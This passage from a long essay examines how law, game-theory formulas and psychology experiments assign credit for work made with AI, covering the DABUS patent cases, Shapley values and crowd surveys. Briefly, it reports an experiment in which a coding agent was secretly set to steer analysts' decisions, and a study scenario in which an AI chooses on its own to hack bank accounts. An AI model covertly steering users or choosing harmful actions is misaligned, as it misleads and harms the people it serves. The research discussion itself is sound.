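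Chinese courts don't accept every such claim. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer could not show enough of the creative process behind them.

### Conceiving an invention

Patent law's test fits mathematics better because it concerns ideas. In the United States, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming in one's mind a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build it without extensive research. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

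A 1994 case about the AIDS drug AZT shows the difference between inventing something and confirming that it works. Scientists at the company Burroughs Wellcome believed that AZT, a compound first made as a possible cancer treatment, would work against HIV. They sent it to the National Institutes of Health, whose scientists tested it on infected human cells. Two rival drug makers argued that the government scientists were co-inventors. The court disagreed on five of the six patents, because the company's scientists already had the complete idea of using AZT against HIV, and the government scientists' tests, though skilled and valuable, only confirmed that it worked.

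A chemist who asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme has a goal. If the system returns a formula, the definite idea first appears in that answer. A colleague who supplied the same formula would be the inventor. By this standard, Erdős's question and OpenAI's prompt were only goals.

The chemist might reply that the law rewards lucky finds. Roy Plunkett received a patent for Teflon, which he discovered in 1938 when a gas cylinder that should have been full seemed empty. But Plunkett had to cut the cylinder open, examine the white solid inside and work out what it was. When a system gives a chemist a formula and explains its use, the system has already done that work.

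### The DABUS applications

Thaler tested patent law with another of his systems, DABUS. He says it devised a flashing emergency light and a food container with a fractal surface without human help. From 2018 he applied for patents around the world and named DABUS as the inventor.

In 2022 an American appeals court rejected the applications because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which it took to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023. Thaler argued there that he owned whatever his machine produced, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. The judges answered that this principle covers physical things, not inventions. They added that the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had said he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

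That remark implies, uncomfortably, that an applicant who describes the machine's part as Thaler did gets nothing, while one who gives a human more credit for the same events may get a patent. Patent offices normally presume that the applicant has named the right inventor, and few cases get a closer examination.

South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office doesn't examine the substance of applications. An Australian judge also ruled for him that year, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2022. Germany's Federal Court of Justice compromised in 2024, requiring a human inventor but accepting a form that named Thaler as the person who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. This wording is more informative than Weil's signature "on behalf of" ChatGPT because readers learn what Thaler and DABUS are each supposed to have done.

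### From significant contribution back to conception

Most inventors who use AI are neither as passive as Thaler claimed to be nor wholly independent of the system. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance for them. It borrowed the rules for joint inventors, under which each person must contribute significantly to the invention, and applied them to a single person working with AI. The guidance went through several of the candidates for credit:

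- Someone who only poses a problem to the system is not an inventor, but a prompt built to draw out a particular solution might be a significant contribution.
- Recognising that the output is useful isn't necessarily enough, though developing it further may be.
- People who design or train a system to solve a specific problem can be inventors of the solution.
- Owning or supervising the system does not make anyone an inventor.

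These distinctions are close to the ones mathematicians need for steering, checking and building. But in November 2025 the Office withdrew the whole document. In its new guidance, the Office reasons that an AI system isn't a person and so can't be a joint inventor. The rules for joint inventors therefore still apply between humans, but not when a single human works with AI. The Office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and says examiners should simply ask whether a human conceived the invention.

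Read strictly, the conception test in the 2025 guidance is harder for users to pass than the 2024 standard, although the guidance looks friendlier to them and, by calling the system a tool, encourages them to claim what it produces. A joint inventor need only have contributed a significant part of the idea, while a sole inventor must have conceived all of it. A chemist who contributed half of a molecule's structure and got the other half from a model could easily meet the 2024 standard. Under the 2025 guidance, the outcome depends on whether examiners count an idea that came from the tool as the chemist's own. Comparing the model to laboratory equipment doesn't settle that, because laboratory equipment doesn't propose molecules.

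Under these rules, the problem poser gets nothing, and the people behind the training data don't count as authors or inventors of the output, though they may have claims over the copying of their own work.

| Rule or decision | Candidate it favours | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (US, 1884) | User, here the photographer | He determined the pose, costume and light |
| *Naruto v. Slater* (US, 2018) | Nobody named; the monkey can't sue | The Copyright Act assumes human authors |
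| *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (US, final in 2026) | Not the system; developer or user left open | The author must be human |
| US Copyright Office on prompts (2025), which Allen is challenging | Nobody for the generated picture; the user for edits and arrangement | Prompts convey ideas but don't control expression |
| UK Act of 1988 | User or developer, whoever made the arrangements | Ownership without a right to be named |
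| Beijing Internet Court (2023) | User | Prompts and settings expressed the user's judgement |
| DABUS rulings (US, 2022; UK, 2023) | Nobody, if no human devised the invention | An inventor must be human |
| DABUS in Germany (2024) | The person who prompted the system | A human inventor, with the system's part stated |
| DABUS in South Africa (2021) | The system as inventor, its owner as patent holder | The office did not examine the substance |
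| US Patent and Trademark Office (2025) | Whoever conceived the invention, often the user; otherwise nobody | AI is a tool |

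## Dividing the credit: formulas and people's judgments

Courts and patent offices mostly decide whether somebody counts as an author or inventor, and seldom how much of the credit each candidate deserves. Some formulas from game theory and computer science divide the credit into shares. Ordinary people also divide it when psychologists ask them who should get the credit for a picture or text that somebody made with AI.

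### Joining one at a time

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what several parties produce together. Imagine that they join the project one at a time, and that each gets whatever the project gains at that moment. This depends on the order in which they join, so the Shapley value takes the average over all possible orders. If there are n parties, and v(S) is what a group S could produce without the others, party i gets

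$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out. It is the only rule with four appealing properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parties get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from two separate projects add up if you treat them as one.

Suppose a solution is worth 1 and requires one problem poser, one developer and one user. Any two of them achieve nothing without the third, so whoever joins last adds its full value. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3.

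Now suppose either of two users could run the system. A user's joining makes the solution possible only if the poser and the developer have already joined and the other user has not. This happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so each user gets 1/12 of the credit, which leaves 5/12 each for the poser and the developer. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Parties who could do each job | Each poser | Each developer | Each user |
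|---|---|---|---|
| 1 poser, 1 developer, 1 user | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 poser, 1 developer, 2 users | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| 1 poser, 2 developers, 2 users | 8/15 | 7/60 | 7/60 |
| 2 posers, 1 developer, 1 user | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 posers, 2 developers, 2 users | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the third row, the problem poser gets more than half the credit. With ten developers and ten users, a single poser would get about 87%. The poser's share grows because the other parties have become easier to replace, even though the poser has only asked the same question as before. This advantage disappears if a second person could have asked the question. Many mathematicians could probably have wondered how often a distance can repeat among n points, but perhaps few could have thought of Riemann's hypothesis.

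The formula also gives credit to parties that people wouldn't normally credit. If a single power company supplies the electricity, it is as necessary as the poser. Each party in the first row would then get 1/4. In the third row, the poser and the power company would get 11/30 each, and each developer and user would get 1/15. A user who did nothing while the other ran the system would get the same share.

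The Shapley value measures how much the result depends on each party. This is useful in a negotiation over money, because a party that nobody can replace can hold out for more. It doesn't show who deserves credit, because it doesn't depend on whether a party contributed skill or only electricity.

### Counting the changes

A formula by Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, at least separates the user who ran the system from the one who was asleep. A party that didn't cause the outcome gets zero. For one that did, the degree of responsibility is

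$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where k is the smallest number of changes you would have to make to the situation before the outcome depended on that party. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6.

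These degrees needn't add up to 1. When a solution requires one poser, one developer and one user, each has degree 1. That fits the idea that people who make different contributions aren't always competing for a fixed amount of credit.

Chockler and Halpern also consider two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had missed. Billy has degree 0, because his throw didn't break the bottle. Suzy has degree 1/2, because you have to take away Billy's throw before the outcome depends on hers.

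This causes a problem when assigning credit. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, so if one had not been released, the world would still have had the other by that evening. Each system would therefore have degree 1/2 for the fact that a proof existed by then, although each had worked out a complete proof. If three more companies had released proofs that day, each system's degree would have dropped to 1/5.

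The formula handles lucky finds better. Chockler and Halpern define a "degree of blame" as, roughly, the degree of responsibility someone should have expected to have before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none knows which. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. In the hunt for large primes, a similar calculation would spread credit over everyone who tested a candidate, as the "et al." in the official announcement does.

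The power company remains a problem, since it has degree 1 whenever the solution depends on it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that considers what is normal. This might exclude the power company, because electricity is normally available, but like Greco's theory it could also take credit away from AI systems as their successes become routine. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions, although moral judgements seem to need them.

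### Subtracting what a machine could do

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a simpler rule for judging a paper as a human contribution. Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, would subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Evaluators would apply the same baseline to every paper, so they wouldn't need to guess who had secretly used AI.

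In Shapley's terms, Guo's rule always counts the machine as joining first. Suppose a model alone could produce 80% of a paper's value and a mathematician alone 60%, while together they produce all of it. Guo's rule credits the mathematician with the remaining 20%. If the mathematician joined first, their share would be 60%. The mathematician's Shapley value is the average of the two, 40%.

There is a good case for Guo's order when a university is hiring, because it can already buy the model's 80% with a subscription and wants to know what a person would add. But the rule gives strange results when it is used to judge what people have achieved. ChatGPT had already proved that Conitzer's problem was NP-hard when he found his own two-page proof. Subtracting what the model could do would leave him with credit for the shorter argument and the slightly stronger result, but not for proving the theorem,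 even though he proved it himself. A mathematician's credit for last year's theorem would also shrink whenever a company released a better model.

*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) similarly argues that credit "should reflect irreplaceability, not volume". In this case study, a physicist supervised an AI agent as it wrote scientific software. The agent did most of the work, but the physicist redesigned the software's architecture, rejected a calibration patch and identified the correct formula. No agent in the study could have made those three interventions, whereas any sufficiently capable coding agent could have fixed the bugs.

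The physicist's interventions seem to deserve a lot of credit, mainly because they took skill and the result depended on that skill. The physicist need not have been irreplaceable to deserve it. The study compares the physicist's role to advising a graduate student, and a student who carries out a difficult experiment deserves credit for it even if another student could have done it equally well.

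### Lists of who did what

A journal can avoid calculating shares by listing what each person did. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, has fourteen roles, from writing the first draft to obtaining funding. In *The Publication Challenges of Group Authorship*, Seadle presents it as an alternative to the habit of referring to a paper by its first author's name, which gives that author more recognition than the others.

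But these lists rely on people's own reports. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025) looked for more objective evidence in the source files of 1.6 million papers, using researchers' personal shorthand commands. These commands can help show who wrote which part of a paper, but the person who typed a proof may not have come up with it.

People who work with AI may not know which ideas were theirs. In *Feels like thinking*, Requarth (2026) bases this worry partly on an Anthropic experiment in which trained analysts worked with a coding agent. The researchers had secretly set the agent to argue for a particular option at each of four judgement calls. An analyst who followed its advice could honestly report making the decision.

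Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, proposes a list designed for AI, with four levels. Humans remain the authors at every level.

| Level | What the AI does | How the paper credits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Carries out computations that people specify | Citation or mention in the methods section |
| 2. Assistant | Suggests or filters options, and people decide | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
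| 3. Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and people validate them | Structured statement of its contribution |
| 4. Autonomous discoverer | Produces the core findings with great independence | Required section on the AI's contribution, plus a statement of human accountability |

This is much more informative than ticking a box saying AI helped. Its weakness is that the levels are defined as if autonomy, intellectual contribution and the opacity of the AI's reasoning all increase together, which they don't always do. Caparelli Piochi gives AlphaFold as an example of a tool, but people can't easily see why it predicts a particular shape. OpenAI's model worked on the unit distance problem with great independence, yet it wrote out its reasoning at length. A single paper may also contain one theorem that a model proved alone and another for which it only checked the spelling,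 so a level for each result would be better than one for the whole paper.

Researchers have also tried to record contributions as they happen. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), for example, traces how a person and an AI system each shape a project's goals, because the final text alone may not show this influence. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), work of this kind suggests that AI may have little influence on the overall direction but more on small decisions, which users don't always notice. The same paper adds that a trace can't determine whether a contribution should reduce anyone's professional credit.

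*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a program that would read the record of who or what contributed to an AI-generated discovery and divide any income into tiny royalties. But a record of 500 steps, which might include the power company's contribution, doesn't show how much each step was worth, so somebody would have to give the program a formula.

### The artist, the technologist and the crowd

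In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, an algorithm-generated portrait, for $432,500. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected, printed and marketed the picture, and none to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old who had shared code that Obvious apparently reused.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presented people with a simplified version of this story. A crowd uploads pictures to a website, a technologist builds software that uses them, an artist works with the software, and a curator picks one of the results and takes it to auction. In the first experiment, with 127 people, those who saw the AI as more human-like than the median participant did gave it an average of 4.75 out of 7 for responsibility, while the others gave it 3.03.

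The second experiment, with 320 people, tested whether the description of the AI changed people's judgments. Some read about a tool called ImageBrush that carried out the artist's simple commands. Others read about SARA, a neural network that planned artworks with minor help from the artist. Those who read about SARA gave more responsibility to the AI and the technologist and less to the artist. When they divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans, they also gave the artist less and the technologist more. In both versions the artist came first, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

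The artist plans the picture in one story and the software plans it in the other, so someone who gives credit for competence should divide it differently in the two cases. The results therefore don't necessarily show that people are easily swayed by words. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of what the AI did from the effect of the human-like language.

### Asking a colleague and asking a machine

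People also judge the same help differently when it comes from an AI system rather than a person. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had used generative AI. Each imagined writing a text at work, 77 with an AI system and 78 with a colleague. They rated the credit for various contributions on a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

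| What the partner does | AI system | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes about as much as the participant | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes the whole text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Writes the whole text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

The AI system got less credit than the colleague for most contributions. The differences for new ideas and for writing the whole text unasked were not statistically significant. Participants gave both partners more credit for contributing to the content than for improving the text's form.

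The last two rows are especially relevant to users. The AI system got significantly more credit for a whole text when it wrote the text unasked, but a colleague didn't. One participant explained that "without my drive in the process, the AI would not have written this article". But a text also depends on the request when a colleague writes it only because you asked. People seem to feel that making a request earns them a share of the credit when a machine carries it out, but not when a person does.

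According to UW Tacoma's *Who Made This?*, Arthur Jago and Glenn Carroll found that people give someone more credit for a piece of work if an algorithm helped than if another person gave identical help. This may be because participants assumed that an algorithm's help required more oversight. The extra credit is reasonable if the user supervises the system, but not if the user sends one prompt and accepts the answer.

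In a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues, cited in *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), people attributed less authorship to a creator the more help the creator received, and this didn't depend entirely on whether the helper was human. In two experiments on plagiarism in *Not All Authors Are Equal*, permission from a human source affected how wrong people thought the copying was, but permission from ChatGPT did not. This is probably because people don't think of ChatGPT as an author that copying could wrong, though they could still think it wrote the text.

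These answers concern imagined cases, and He and colleagues' participants all worked for one company. Nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their jobs. A study of real work by art students also found that evaluators gave lower authorship scores to students who had used AI. But *Generative AI in creative education* warns that other differences between the students, such as their earlier habits or the kind of art they made, might explain the lower scores.

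### Robin's blog post

The largest of these experiments tested whether people also give a user less blame when AI does the writing. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, recruited 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore in the summer of 2023. Participants read about Robin, who writes a blog post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model personalised by further training on Robin's own writing, and then skims the post and publishes it. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

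The table shows the differences between the average ratings, in points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Credit lost by using a standard model instead of no AI | Credit gained by using a personalised model instead of a standard one | Blame added by using a standard model instead of no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 18.5* | 14.3* | 11.4* |
| United States | 24.7* | 17.6* | 5.5 |
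| China | 11.8* | 5.1 | −3.1 |
| Singapore | no data | 17.6* | no data |

A programming error spoiled Singapore's ratings for writing without AI. In the other three countries, using a standard model reduced Robin's credit but didn't significantly reduce the blame, and in Britain the blame increased. As one participant put it, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." These results support the credit–blame asymmetry as a description of how people judge. They also fit the explanation that people assign credit and blame for different tasks, since the model took over the writing but Robin neglected the checking in every version.

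More surprisingly, Robin gets about as much credit for a post written with the personalised model as for one written without AI, despite doing no more work than with a standard model. Participants explained that the personalised model drew on Robin's earlier writing and ideas, so they were in effect crediting someone whose work was in the training data. That is easier to justify for Robin than for everyone whose theorems a general model has learned from, because the personalised model is meant to reproduce one identifiable person's skill. But the credit is fair only if the useful part of the post came from that skill. For example, Robin deserves credit for the jokes if they came from Robin's old posts and the facts came from the standard training data.

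### Do people think like the formulas?

If people divided credit by how much the result depended on each party, they would give equal shares to two parties whenever the result needed both equally. Carro and Lagnado (2026) test this directly in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, though their experiments are about harm rather than success. British and American participants read about a user and an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. They rated how much each party caused the loss and deserved blame, and how likely the loss would have been without that party.

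In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. Participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without the user or without the AI. But they rated the user as more of a cause (82 out of 100, against 62 for the AI) and far more blameworthy (87 against 47). So the difference in ratings came from something other than how much the loss depended on each, probably from who had decided what to do.

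When the user only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI became the main cause, rated about 80 against the user's 51. Letting the AI also choose the goal made little further difference. If people judge successes in the same way, they would see OpenAI's model as the main cause of the unit distance proof, because its prompt set a goal but suggested no method. However, when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack, the person's rating was above 90 and the AI's below 30. Participants held a person more responsible than an AI for the same choice, much as He and colleagues' participants gave a colleague more credit for the same writing.

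People's ratings also differ from both formulas in how they change when another party is added. A fourth necessary party lowers everyone's Shapley value from 1/3 to 1/4 but leaves everyone's degree of responsibility at 1. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had neglected safety tests or ignored their results, ratings for the user fell but those for the AI hardly changed. In another experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model and a program that carries out its plans. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, this lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing and the researchers hadn't asked participants to divide a fixed total.

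That last result is a reason not to treat people's judgements as a measure of how much credit each party deserves. People do consider some things that the formulas ignore, such as who made the decisions and whether a contribution affected the content or only the form. But their judgements also depend on how many parties the story mentions, and a user's credit for a proof shouldn't change because a journalist writes "the model, the subagents and the grader" instead of "the AI system".

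None of these experiments was about a mathematical proof, and none separated the person who posed the problem from the user. A participant in the survey by He and colleagues came close to making that distinction. They would treat an AI system as the primary author of anything published without human review, and added, "Human gets acknowledgment if they suggested the topic." Erdős received similar credit in the companion paper on the unit distance proof.
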